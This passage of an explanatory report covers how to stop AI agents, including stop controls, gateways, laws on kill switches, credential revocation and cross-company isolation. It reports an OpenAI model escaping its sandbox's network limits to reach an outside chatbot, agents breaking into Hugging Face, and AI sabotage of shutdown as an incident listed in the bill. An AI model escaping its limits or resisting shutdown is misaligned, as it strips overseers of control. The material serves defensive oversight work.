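The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives an order, so they exclude the time spent deciding whether to stop. NDTV reports that in September 2026, two months before the announcement, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the internet restrictions of its training sandbox and reached an outside chatbot. A monitoring system detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run did not stop automatically, and staff shut it down by hand about 2.5 hours later. The delay came largely from uncertainty about whether to stop the run. OpenAI said the failure of the automatic stop had led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

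That delay is more than 250 times as long as Control Room's stated maximum. How much Control Room would have shortened it depends on what went wrong. It would have helped if the monitor had ordered a stop and the run's own code had failed to carry it out. But if the monitor had sent no order, or if the reviewer had believed the run had already stopped, carrying out orders faster would have made little difference. The Insider reports that a separate model now monitors the training of every frontier model and can itself order a stop through Control Room. This removes the wait for a human decision in cases the monitor recognises as serious enough.

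Most halt tests skip this stage because they begin when someone presses stop. In the accounts-payable example, the test would start timing at the operator's order, although the first unexplained payment might have gone out that morning. To find out how long a bad agent would keep working, an operator needs to time the whole interval from the first sign of trouble until the agent stops, including the time people spend deciding who may give the order and whether the evidence justifies it.

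After the September incident, OpenAI also took measures that a stop control does not provide. It paused some training, evaluation and other model use involving tools for its most capable models, its second pause in three months after its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to The Insider, when training resumed on 1 October, the company had disconnected the models from the internet. This isolation protects against a model that is still running, whereas Control Room can act only after a person or monitor has noticed a problem.

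### What a gateway product can stop

A firm that rents its models can't build a check into the inference engine. It can buy a gateway, which may cover the agent's requests to its model, its tool calls or both. The accounts-payable firm might buy one with a button marked "kill switch". The button's effect depends on which traffic passes through the gateway.

If the gateway handles only requests to the model, pressing the button has much the same effect as a stop order in Control Room. The agent gets no further output, but its process may continue and its credentials still work. A gateway that handles tool calls is more useful to this firm because it can refuse the next payment request even if the agent's process is still running. But it can't withdraw a payment that the provider has already accepted, or block the sub-agent on the vendor's servers.

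Where the credentials are kept also matters. If the agent holds the payment key, it or anyone who has copied the key can try to reach the provider by another route. If the gateway holds the key and adds it to each approved request, the agent never sees it, and blocking the agent at the gateway comes close to revoking its access. The key remains valid, however, so the firm still has to check whether anyone else has a copy. A dashboard could show the agent as "blocked" in both cases.

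Before buying, the firm can list every service on which the agent has an account and check whether the agent's traffic to each one has to pass through the gateway. The kill switch does not cover any service the agent can reach without going through the gateway.

### What laws and official advice require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make human oversight possible. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. The Act became law in 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems take effect later than most of its other rules. The high-risk categories include certain uses in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, so an agent that pays a firm's invoices would probably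 fall outside them.

Whether stopping an agent satisfies Article 14 depends largely on the meaning of "safe state". With a factory machine, it is usually possible to say which position of the moving parts is safe. An agent's software, however, might be idle while a harmful payment waits in another company's queue. One could argue that the system has not reached a safe state, or that the queue isn't part of the AI system and the AI provider only has to make sure the system itself stops. The article's wording allows either reading because it doesn't mention credentials, delegated work or other organisations' systems.

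The proposed US law concentrates on the developers of the largest models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), says the bill's two main parts would require developers to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to slow down or shut down a system that can cause catastrophic harm.

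According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would generally cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company would also have to offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The company would need to be able to stop the model from processing new requests, cut off or restrict users, block suspicious accounts, reduce the model's computing power, disable particular capabilities and shut the model down completely.

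The Secretary could issue an emergency order after deciding that an incident listed in the bill had occurred. These incidents include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, and unintended AI conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first tell a company to disable one capability. The company would carry out the order itself because the bill gives the government no direct access to its servers. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that a company defying an emergency shutdown order could face civil penalties of up to $20 million a day.

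According to Anadolu Agency, the bill would also require the company, after the stop, to preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and operational records, notify affected users where possible and confirm that it had taken the required measures. Federal officials could then check this themselves through audits, operational data, on-site inspections or other forensic reviews. These provisions correspond to two of the later steps, keeping evidence and confirming the result.

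But the officials would be checking measures that apply to the developer's model. The power to "cut off users" ends customers' access to the model but doesn't affect the access they have given their agents to other systems. Suppose the government ordered the developer to shut down the model behind the accounts-payable agent. The developer might comply within minutes, and inspectors might confirm that the model was processing no requests. But the firm's payment key would still work, and the batch would still go out at eleven. Other customers' agents would have stopped mid-task at the same moment, and each customer would have to find and deal with its own unfinished work.

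The order might not halt the agent. Anadolu Agency notes that developers could also have to move services that depend on the affected model to a backup system or an earlier version. This could prevent a dangerous interruption at a hospital or a bank, but it would also let an agent continue on a different model with the same credentials and task list. That may be desirable if the fault lies in the newer model, but if an attacker has taken control of the agent through its stored instructions, the attacker may stay in control after the model changes. A harness that automatically switches to another supplier when its usual model stops responding creates the same problem, so a firm that plans to halt agents by cutting off their model needs to disable any such switch first.

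The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has issued interim advice, which is not legally binding, for organisations that run agents. The advice covers network access as well as the connection to the model, so an organisation that follows it has to deal with at least part of isolation.

| Text | Status | Who would act | What it asks for at the halt | Later steps it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
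| Article 14, EU AI Act | Law, with later start dates for high-risk systems | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A way for human overseers to interrupt the system | A "safe state", without further detail |
| AI Kill Switch Act, United States | Bill introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 | Developers of the largest commercial models | The ability to slow, suspend or shut down the model | Preserving records and confirming the ordered measures |
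| National Cyber Security Centre interim advice, United Kingdom | Guidance of 20 August 2026 | Organisations that run agents | Disconnecting agents from the infrastructure running their models | Restricting network access |

It is easier to write a law that requires a company to have a stop control than one that requires it to complete a shutdown. A regulator can name the company responsible for the control, and the company can readily demonstrate it. Responsibility for revoking an agent's credentials is harder to assign, because they often come from organisations that the company does not control. If the law required the company to revoke "all access", compliance would partly depend on other organisations, such as its payment provider.

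After an ordinary computer break-in, security teams normally revoke any credentials the intruder might hold and check that containment has worked before they restart the affected systems. Both practices apply just as well to agents. A company can have the stop that Article 14 or the US bill describes without having done either.

The check before restart is especially important because a restart can undo a shutdown that seemed complete. Suppose the accounts-payable firm halts its agent on Monday and wants to use it again on Tuesday. If the new copy starts under the old identity, it may pick up Monday's queue and repeat the payments that caused the alarm. Before starting it, the firm should confirm that the old credentials no longer work and that every task from Monday has a final status. If the vendor has not answered, the firm can keep the agent off or start a replacement with new credentials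 and an empty queue. Either way, it still has to find out what the vendor's sub-agent is doing.

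## Why can credentials keep working after the agent has stopped?

When the accounts-payable agent reads the ledger, it sends its token with the request. The ledger checks the token but not whether the agent is still running. If the agent passed the token to another program before the operator pressed stop, or an attacker copied it, that program or attacker may still be able to use it. How long a credential keeps working depends on its type, how the ledger checks it and whether anyone has cancelled it.

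### Who issues, holds, checks and cancels a credential

The identity team can cancel the ledger token at the service that issued it, but the ledger checks the token, so the cancellation has no effect until it reaches the ledger. The payment provider both checks and cancels its own key, so it doesn't need to notify another system.

Most tokens work for anyone who presents them. Copies may exist in the harness's memory, in a log file or on the vendor's servers, and ending the agent's process clears only its own memory. Cancelling the token at the issuer invalidates every copy, wherever it is stored. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) also describes proof of possession, which requires whoever presents a token to show that they control something else, such as a private cryptographic key. The paper is a draft guide from the US standards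 agency NIST for federal agencies and their cloud providers. If the key existed only inside the agent's process, a copied token becomes useless when the process ends.

Credentials also differ in how long they last and whether they can be used to get new ones. A static key, such as the payment provider's, never expires, so it works until someone disables or deletes it. An access token opens particular services for a limited time, which Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend keeping to an hour or less. When an access token expires, the harness sends a refresh token to the issuer to get a new one. Refresh tokens therefore usually last longer than access tokens, though they can't open the ledger themselves.

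Cloud providers issue temporary credentials for using storage, databases and other resources. Those from Amazon Web Services (AWS) last 12 hours by default and can last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. Many programs get their credentials by taking on a role, a set of permissions that several programs can share. On AWS, role credentials last one hour by default and 12 hours at most.

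An agent that hands work to a sub-agent may pass along a copy of its own token or have the issuer create a new one. A copy stops working when the original does, but a new token has its own expiry date and may keep working after the agent's token is cancelled.

### How a revocation reaches the service that must refuse

Many services issue tokens under OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving software limited access to an account. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, set out how a program gives up a token:

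1. The program sends the token to the issuer, together with its own credentials.
2. The issuer checks those credentials and confirms that it issued the token to this program. If not, it refuses the request.
3. The issuer invalidates the token and, depending on its policy, related tokens.
4. The issuer sends back a success code.

The standard, by Lodderstedt and colleagues, gives the examples of a user logging out or uninstalling an app, where the program giving up the token is still running. In an emergency shutdown, the program entitled to request cancellation is the harness, which the operator has just killed. The firm's only copy of the token may have been lost with it. The identity team therefore needs a control at the issuer that can cancel tokens by the agent's name, without the token itself. The standard allows an issuer to invalidate tokens on its own initiative to deal with a security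 threat, but leaves the design of that control to the issuer.

The success code is weak evidence that the intended token was revoked, because the issuer also sends it when the submitted token was already invalid and there is nothing left to revoke. An administrator who pastes in last week's token by mistake sees the same reply as one who revokes today's. If the issuer replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the program must assume under the standard that the token still exists.

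The standard also requires issuers to be able to revoke refresh tokens, but only recommends that they be able to revoke access tokens. An identity service can therefore comply with the standard and have no way to cancel the access token that the agent was using when it stopped. Revoking the refresh token then prevents renewal, but the current access token works until it expires. Conversely, an issuer that revokes an access token may leave the refresh token valid.

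After the issuer revokes a token, whether the ledger still accepts it depends on how the ledger checks tokens. Many access tokens carry all the information a service needs, along with the issuer's digital signature. The ledger can verify the signature and expiry date without contacting the issuer. Revocation changes neither, so the ledger will accept the revoked token until it expires, unless it receives notice of the revocation some other way.

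Alternatively, the ledger can check with the issuer whether a token is still active. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) describes a method in which the service sends the token to the issuer, which replies that it is active or inactive. Services may cache the reply, as OpenAI's inference engines do with approvals from Control Room, but Richer warns that a revoked token can then work until the cached reply expires. A service that handles sensitive data can turn caching off and accept the extra traffic. The firm also has to decide whether the ledger should reject tokens when it can't reach the issuer.

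A reply of "inactive" doesn't prove that the ledger is refusing the token. The issuer returns the same reply, without a reason, if the token has been revoked, if the issuer has never seen it, or if the service making the query isn't permitted to check it. An administrator who queries from the wrong account could therefore get "inactive" for a token that still works. And if the ledger checks signatures locally, it can keep accepting a token that the issuer correctly reports as inactive.

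Galluzzo and Regenscheid explain why organisations accept this weakness. Checking credentials centrally makes them easier to revoke, but people have historically considered it too slow for large, decentralised systems, and it rarely works between organisations. Local checking scales better and works across organisations. An agent that uses services from several companies is likely to depend on it.

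A third approach is for the issuer to send a notice when something changes. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines standard notices, including one that a session has ended and one that a credential has changed. A notice can identify a single session or cover every session that matches a combination, such as a user and a device. It can also state when the revocation happened, so the recipient can work out how late the notice arrived.

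The OpenID Foundation, which publishes standards for login systems, approved the final version of the standard in September 2025. The work took more than six years, according to Tulshibagwale (2025) in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*. Products may support only part of the standard. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) covers notices of revoked sessions, changed credentials and non-compliant devices, but it doesn't require a product to support every use. A firm that buys a compliant product should therefore ask whether the product acts on revoked sessions. Even then, a service can acknowledge a notice while the gateways behind it still accept the credential, as Liu and colleagues' experiment showed.

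AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that no one can revoke these credentials once AWS has issued them. An administrator can still block their use, because AWS checks a credential's permissions at every request. The administrator adds a rule that denies everything to credentials issued before a certain time, which AWS's page on disabling permissions describes as revoking them. The credentials remain valid but no longer allow their holder to do anything. AWS cautions that such a change may take a few minutes to apply, so this method also has a delay.

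As a last resort, the issuer can withdraw the key it uses to sign tokens. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe removing that key from the issuer's published list, after which services no longer recognise its signatures. Once services have fetched the new list, even those that check tokens locally will reject the agent's token. They will also reject every other token signed with that key, so everyone at the firm may have to log in again. Routinely replacing a signing key doesn't have this effect, because issuers normally let the old and new keys overlap to avoid interrupting anyone.

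### How long access can last

For any one credential, residual access (access that still works after the shutdown order) ends when the credential expires or when the service that checks it starts to refuse it, whichever comes first. If credential *i* has a remaining lifetime of L_i, and the revocation takes D_i to reach the service that checks it, its residual access is

R_i = min(L_i, D_i)

The figure for the whole system is the longest of these:

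R = max(R_1, R_2, ..., R_n)

Both times are measured from the shutdown order, so D_i includes the time people take to revoke the credential as well as any delay from stored replies or slow notices. If the revocation never reaches the service, D_i is infinite and the credential works until it expires. If several services accept the same credential, D_i is the delay at the slowest of them.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent has three tokens when the operator orders the shutdown at 4 p.m., and the identity team revokes all three immediately. The agent has already passed the token for the firm's document archive to the sub-agent on the vendor's servers.

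| Token | How the service checks it | Remaining lifetime | Delay before revocation takes effect | Residual access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger token, valid for 60 minutes, issued 10 minutes earlier | Locally | 50 minutes | Infinite | 50 minutes |
| Purchase-order token, valid for 60 minutes, issued 10 minutes earlier | Queries the issuer and reuses the reply for 5 minutes | 50 minutes | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 5 minutes |
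| Archive token, valid for 8 hours, issued 1 hour earlier and passed to the sub-agent | Locally | 7 hours | Infinite | 7 hours |

The system's residual access is seven hours, and the sub-agent can read the archive until 11 p.m. (The payments due at that hour don't depend on this token.)

The system's figure will fall only if the archive improves. If the purchase-order service stopped reusing replies, its own figure would fall to almost nothing, but the system's would still be seven hours. If the archive queried the issuer and reused replies for five minutes, the system's figure would drop to 50 minutes, and the ledger would be the next service to improve.

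The payment key has no expiry date, so its residual access lasts until the provider disables it. If the firm reaches the provider at six and the provider disables the key ten minutes later, the residual access is 2 hours and 10 minutes. If nobody calls, there is no limit on how long the key works, or on the system's residual access.

Refresh tokens need more care because they can be used to get new access tokens after the shutdown order. Suppose an attacker has a copy of the agent's refresh token, and the identity team takes 20 minutes to revoke it. Just before 4:20, the attacker uses it to get a new 60-minute ledger token, which the ledger accepts until almost 5:20. The firm expected access to the ledger to end at 4:50, when the only ledger token on its list expired. A refresh token can extend access to a locally checked service after the shutdown order by the time it takes to revoke the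 refresh token plus the full lifetime of one access token. This is a good reason to cancel refresh tokens and other credentials that can create new ones before the tokens they have already produced.

Some services use a token only to start a session of their own. Galluzzo and Regenscheid define the validity period of an identity token as the time during which a service may accept it to start a session. That definition does not require the session to end when the token expires. A session that can outlast its token should be on the list as a separate credential, with its own remaining lifetime and delay.

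### Credentials missing from the list

The firm can include only the credentials it knows about. Because the system's figure is the maximum across its credentials, leaving one out can make the result far too low but never too high. If a firm lists 49 of its agent's 50 credentials and the missing one is a static key that a developer pasted into a settings file, the true figure has no limit.

Credentials created from other credentials are easy to miss. AWS advises customers who disable an exposed key to consider separately invalidating any temporary credentials obtained with it, because these can stay valid after the key stops working. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe the same problem with identity tokens, which prove who a user is. An identity token often has many access tokens associated with it, and they write that cutting off all of these is extremely complicated with local checking and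 may be technically impossible.

Revoking every token an issuer has recorded does not affect forged tokens, because they don't appear in any issuer's records. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recount an attack in which foreign intruders used a stolen signing key to forge tokens. Several government agencies' email systems accepted the tokens because the check that should have rejected the key failed, and the intruders took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. An attacker who had taken over the accounts-payable agent would need access to the identity service's signing key to do this, so it is a much less likely problem than a forgotten static key.

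To build an inventory, the firm can compare the credentials its issuers have created with those its services have accepted. Galluzzo and Regenscheid require tamper-resistant logs of token events, and Cappalli and Tulshibagwale define notices that a service can send when it starts a session or detects one in use. The firm needs both sources because an issuer's log may not show that the archive turned a token into a longer session, and records of use leave out a spare key that nobody has used yet. If a service has accepted a token that no issuer has on record, either the firm's records are incomplete or the token is forged.

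For each credential, the identity team needs an entry that lists its name, every service that accepts it, how each service checks it, when it expires, what other credentials it can create and who can cancel it. With those details, the firm can calculate the agent's residual access before an emergency and decide whether seven hours is acceptable.

Credentials are harder to trace and revoke when programs share a role. If the accounts-payable agent and a reporting program both use the same role, the logs may not show clearly which of them obtained a particular credential, and revoking the role's sessions interrupts both. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of responses to a NIST consultation, lists Okta, Cloudflare and the OpenID Foundation among the organisations that favour giving agents their own identities, with limited permissions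 and revocation at machine speed. With a separate identity, the firm can cut off the agent without first checking who else will lose access. Where programs already share a role, AWS lets an administrator deny only the agent's sessions, provided the administrator can tell which ones they are.

### New tokens for a restarted agent

Suppose that by half past four, every service refuses every credential on the firm's list. A minute later, a monitoring program starts a replacement agent, which authenticates to the identity service as usual and receives a new ledger token. The old tokens still no longer work, and the calculation of residual access was correct for each of them, but the agent can read the ledger again.

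AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes how to end a role's sessions. The procedure denies access to everyone using the role at that moment, but legitimate users can then obtain new credentials. This works well against a thief who has stolen a session but can't log in. In an agent shutdown, the agent is the legitimate user, so it too can obtain new credentials.

The rule denies access to temporary credentials that AWS issued before a cutoff time, so it doesn't affect credentials issued later. AWS notes that the rule also doesn't apply to requests signed with a user's long-term keys. Ending an agent's sessions therefore doesn't stop it from using any long-term key it has.

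According to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, a user can request new temporary credentials only while it has permission to do so. Removing that permission stops a restarted agent from getting in, but the credentials it already has may work for up to 36 hours. The identity team therefore has to end the current sessions too, and it makes sense to block new credentials first. Otherwise, the agent could start a new session before the block is in place.

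The team must also choose between disabling a credential and deleting it. AWS recommends disabling an exposed key first, since someone can restore it if an important application turns out to need it. This helps in the first minutes of a shutdown, when nobody is sure what else depends on the key. But anyone with permission to manage keys may be able to turn it back on, so if the agent's own identity has that permission, the team must remove it as well.

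### What short-lived credentials can and cannot fix

Short token lifetimes limit access after a shutdown without anyone having to cancel a token. If the sub-agent had received a one-hour archive token instead of an eight-hour one, it could have used it for at most an hour after the shutdown order. The token expires without any message having to reach the archive, so the limit holds even if the halt has cut the network between the archive and the identity service. The limit also applies to tokens missing from the inventory, as long as the issuer gives every token a short lifetime.

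Shorter-lived tokens have to be renewed more often. An agent that runs 24 hours a day needs 24 one-hour tokens a day for each service, or 288 five-minute ones. If a firm has 200 agents that each use five services, its identity service has to issue 24,000 one-hour tokens a day or 288,000 five-minute ones. The firm also depends more on that service. In a ten-minute outage, every five-minute token will expire, compared with about one in six one-hour tokens if agents renew them at the last moment. Losing access prevents agents from doing harm with those tokens, but also from doing useful work such as paying suppliers.

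Some organisations prefer to give tokens longer lifetimes and rely on notices of changes to end sessions early. *CAEP Use Case* (Tulshibagwale, 2024) reports that Microsoft extends token lifetimes from one hour to 24 where it can end sessions in response to changes at the identity provider. Tulshibagwale, who recommends this approach to other organisations, is the technology chief of SGNL, a company in this field.

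If a shutdown order is equally likely to come at any point in a token's life, a one-hour token with no notices stays valid for an average of 30 minutes after the order. A 24-hour token has an average of 12 hours left, but it stays usable only if the notice fails. If notices otherwise work instantly, the two designs leave the same average residual access when one notice in 24, or about 4 per cent, fails. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, the longer token's average drops to about seven minutes, but when a notice does fail, an attacker may have access for up to a full day. Notices may also fail more often in an emergency, if the halt cuts the network. An organisation that worries mainly about the worst case should keep token lifetimes short and use notices to end access sooner.

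A short token lifetime limits access only if the issuer refuses renewal. A five-minute token that the agent can always renew gives it access for as long as a permanent key would. Halting the harness stops its own renewals, but a restarted agent or someone with a copy of the refresh token can continue them. The OAuth revocation standard is strictest here, requiring every compliant issuer to be able to revoke refresh tokens. Galluzzo and Regenscheid see an advantage in this because an issuer can cut off new tokens at one point without the overhead of making every access token revocable.

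For refresh tokens that software uses without a person present, Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend extra controls, such as registering the devices that may use the token and looking for signs of compromise. They suggest that organisations might require a new login each time for higher-assurance work instead of using refresh tokens. That is harder for an agent that works through the night, because either a person has to be available to log in or the agent has to store a secret to log in by itself. A stored secret is another long-lived credential that the identity team has to be able to cancel. Galluzzo and Regenscheid wrote for organisations in general, and KPMG reports that guidance tailored to AI agents is to follow.

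For the ledger, the firm could combine one-hour tokens with a control that blocks all renewals under the agent's identity. If the identity team used the control at ten past four, access to the ledger would end by ten past five, even if no notice reached the ledger. The team could test this in advance with a credential created for the purpose. This would not work for the payment key unless the provider offers short-lived tokens.

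## Who can isolate resources that the operator does not control?

Suppose the operator has halted the accounts-payable agent by one minute past four. The operator can also close routes on the firm's own network, but it doesn't control the vendor's servers or the payment provider's queue. Reid and colleagues use the phrase "unilateral reach" for an organisation's power to act across a system on its own. Beyond that reach, isolation depends on other organisations' decisions. Firms can also misjudge their reach. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may think it governs every agent in a system when a customer or supplier is using an agent too.

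### What each level of isolation leaves connected

| Level | How to isolate the agent there | What may stay connected | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | End or freeze the agent's program | Other programs it started, and jobs scheduled on the same machine | Operator |
| Host | Shut down the machine or quarantine it | Copies on other machines, and queues hosted elsewhere | Operator or cloud team |
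| Network | Block traffic to and from the agent's part of the network | Systems on the same side of the block, and work already handed to the other side | Network team |
| Cloud account | Suspend the account or deny all its requests | Services outside the account | Cloud administrators |
| Outside service | Suspend the agent's account with that service | Instructions the service has already accepted or passed on | The service's provider, or the firm if the service gives it the controls |

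Cutting off more systems stops more of the agent's activity but also interrupts more of other people's work. If the agent shares a machine with the payroll software, shutting the machine down could delay wages, so the operator has to consult the payroll team first. The operator can act alone if the agent has its own machine. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the National Cyber Security Centre advises separating agents, their supporting infrastructure and the model service where possible, and blocking network connections by default. The firm then has to permit each connection individually, which gives the operator a list of routes to close.

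Cutting the power is not always the best way to isolate a machine. Perez points out that it may corrupt the logs investigators need, while leaving effects on other systems in place. Quarantining the machine while it stays switched on avoids that risk to the logs. But some firewalls apply new rules only to new connections, so the operator may have to close existing connections separately.

### Where delegated work goes

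The effect of cancelling a task depends on how far the task has progressed. Zhu and Wang note that a system can often discard a task that an agent has only proposed. An accepted task may be in a queue that survives a restart, and a running task may also have its own credentials.

If the firm runs the message queue, the operator can pause it. Pausing the queue is safer than emptying it because other programs' messages stay intact and investigators can see what the agent sent. But a program that has already collected a message will continue processing it, so the operator must also check the programs that read from the queue.

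Scheduled jobs are easier to overlook because they do nothing until they are due. The operator can disable those in the firm's cloud account. If the agent scheduled a job on the vendor's servers, the vendor has to remove it. A network block at the firm helps only if the job needs to connect to the firm.

The vendor's sub-agent also works for the procurement department, so the vendor has to end one department's authority without ending the other's. *VERA* (2026) proposes a way to revoke authority in agent systems that span several companies, in which each revocation would identify the one delegation that has ended. A sub-agent would keep working while it had another valid authorisation and would have to stop once it had none.

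Revocations can interact, however. Suppose accounts payable and procurement both withdraw their authority at four o'clock. If the vendor considers each request separately, neither stops the sub-agent, because the other department's authorisation seems to remain, even though the two requests together leave the sub-agent with no authority. *VERA* therefore requires a system to work out the joint effect of simultaneous revocations.

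A firm can also limit delegation before it happens. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a paper on data sharing between organisations, argues that the owner of data should have a say in whether the recipient can pass it to a sub-agent. The owner sets a limit on what any sub-agent may access, and revoking the agreement ends access for the whole chain. Revocation is quick, but it stops legitimate work in the chain too. The limit also doesn't control the messages agents send each other. If the accounts-payable agent has already copied supplier details into a message to the sub-agent, withdrawing access to the originals doesn't remove the copies.

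An expiry time helps when nobody can reach the sub-agent. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, has each delegation record include an expiry time and the longest acceptable delay in revocation. A delegation can't outlast the one it came from:

expiry(sub-agent's authority) ≤ expiry(agent's authority)

If the agent's authority to match invoices ended at five, the sub-agent's would end by then too, even if the firm couldn't reach the vendor. The firm would need to include this limit in its contract with the vendor.

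Instructions that another company has accepted are the hardest to deal with. Zhu and Wang would require the firm to account for anything a provider accepts before it starts refusing the agent's authority. If the payment provider disabled the key at ten past six, the firm would have to trace any payment instruction the provider had accepted since the shutdown order at four. Zhu and Wang also argue that a service can't help prove a shutdown if it offers no reliable way to query a task, refuse old authority, enforce an expiry time or confirm a final result. A firm can check for these features when choosing a provider.

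### What the firm can cut, request and no longer undo

By ten past four, the operator has done almost everything it can do alone. The vendor and the payment provider control most of the remaining steps.

| Resource | What the firm can do itself | What it has to request | What a shutdown cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Stop the agent from submitting more | A hold on the batch due at eleven, or its withdrawal | Payments that have settled |
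| Vendor's sub-agent | Stop sending it invoices and block its connections to the firm | An end to its remaining tasks and deletion of its copies | Its use of data it has already read or passed on |
| Supplier orders | Hold back the records the agent changed | The supplier's agreement to cancel a delivery | Work the supplier has already done |

Reid and colleagues explain that commitments between companies are hard to reverse because the other company may ship goods, set aside stock or hire subcontractors before anyone notices a mistake. In one of their examples, a buyer cuts its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation, but the agent checked its limit only at the start and agrees to a purchase above the new limit. The buyer's permission system contains the correct limit, but the seller has a deal, and the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's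 dispute process.

The firm might have one crude way to stop the payments without the provider. If the provider collects the money only when the batch goes out, finance staff could move the money out of the account first. Wage and tax payments from the same account might then fail too. The operator probably couldn't do this alone, and the finance director might reasonably refuse.

### Technical ability, permission and legal right

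To isolate a resource, someone needs the technical ability, their organisation's permission and the legal right to do it. These often belong to different people, so isolation can stall even when every control works. For example, an engineer at the payment provider may be able to hold a batch with one command but need a manager's approval. The manager may approve but be unsure whether the contract allows it.

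Technical ability only helps if someone is available to use it. The vendor's software might have a reliable command for ending a customer's tasks, but if the support desk closes at five and the firm's request arrives at ten past, nobody will run it until morning.

Permission can be delayed when people disagree about the order. Suppose the operator wants to hold the batch because it doesn't recognise a supplier, but the head of procurement says the supplier is new and genuine. Both have relevant information, and the provider can't settle the dispute. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the company's chief information officer gets to stop an AI system built into the company's software. Gulf News observes that technical teams may know how to disconnect a system, while business and risk teams know what the interruption could affect. It recommends deciding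 before an incident who can stop an activity and who can approve a restart.

A recipient may also be unable to tell whether a request is genuine. The payment provider can't freeze a customer's payments just because someone phones and asks, since the caller could be a competitor or a blackmailer. An email from the accounts-payable mailbox may not be proof either, because the agent, or an attacker who controls it, might be able to send one. The provider is right to call back the contact it has on file, but if that person has left the firm, the request stalls.

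The legal right to isolate a resource depends largely on the contract. The vendor's contract might let the firm end the service with 30 days' notice but not mention suspending it immediately. The vendor's lawyers might worry that stopping the sub-agent would breach the vendor's obligations to procurement. The provider's contract might allow customers to withdraw a payment only until six o'clock on the day it is due. A request at half past six would need the provider's agreement, even though the money would not leave for more than four hours.

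Other people's dependence on a service can also prevent or widen a stop. If the vendor could stop the sub-agent only by shutting down a server that serves 40 other customers, it might refuse. In a case Perez describes, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. An organisation that may have to obey a narrow order needs a way to stop only what the order covers.

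### Who may order a stop, and where control must sit

Perez's *The Law of Stop* argues that stopping a dangerous machine takes more than a stop button. Society also has to decide who may press it, what evidence justifies pressing it and whose knowledge counts when people disagree. These questions are fairly easy for an escalator, because the danger is visible, anyone nearby can act and stopping is usually safe. With an AI agent, the person with legal authority to stop it may lack the technical means, the person who first notices the danger may have neither, and the company that profits from the agent may have little incentive to stop it.

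Perez identifies six places where someone could intervene: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the computer chips, and the power supply. Different companies usually control them, and stopping the system at one can leave activity running at another.

Perez proposes that the law require whoever controls each place to maintain a way of stopping the system there and to use it when ordered. The parties would agree on a binding interruption plan before deployment. A public agency would also have emergency authority over infrastructure companies, such as those that supply computing power or host models. None of the 40 laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed requires companies sharing a deployment to cooperate in stopping it.

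Adding places where an agent can be stopped creates more opportunities for someone to impersonate an authorised person. Perez would have the recipient verify who sent an order and whether that person may order that intervention. These checks, and the means of carrying out the order, must work independently of the agent. The agent should not be able to decide whether a valid order binds it or to disable the control.

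The payment provider could meet this requirement by keeping a public cryptographic key for each person at the firm who may order a hold. It could then verify a signed order without phoning anyone. *VERA* similarly requires that a company be able to check what a revocation covers using signed evidence it already has. The order should name the agent and state when it expires, so that nobody can reuse it months later. The firm must also keep the signing keys where the agent can't reach them.

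Perez supports the proposal with a study of 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms, classified by two language models from different companies. In about 80 per cent of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical capacity to stop for physical harms and agentic systems. For agents, this is stronger support for a duty to build controls than for new powers to order their use. The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how often stops are missing overall, because the database collects reports of harm and so tends to omit systems that someone stopped in time.

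Companies sometimes cooperate without a legal duty. Security companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage web addresses worked together to contain the Conficker worm, a self-spreading malicious program that appeared in 2008. Their arrangement was voluntary, and one participant said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A contract can create a firmer duty without a new law, and Perez accepts contracts as a source of stopping authority. But the accounts-payable firm's contracts bind only the companies that sign them. If the vendor rents its servers from another company, it needs its own agreement with that company.

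### One central authority or several

Giving one person or team authority over the whole shutdown removes many of these delays and prevents arguments about who is in charge. If the firm created an emergency account that could stop the agent, revoke its ledger token, end its tasks at the vendor and hold its payments, one person could do in minutes what might otherwise take all evening.

An attacker who takes over such an account could halt the firm's payments on the day wages are due, and could steal money if the account can also create credentials or release payments. The account might also fail when needed, for example because it depends on the same login system as the agent.

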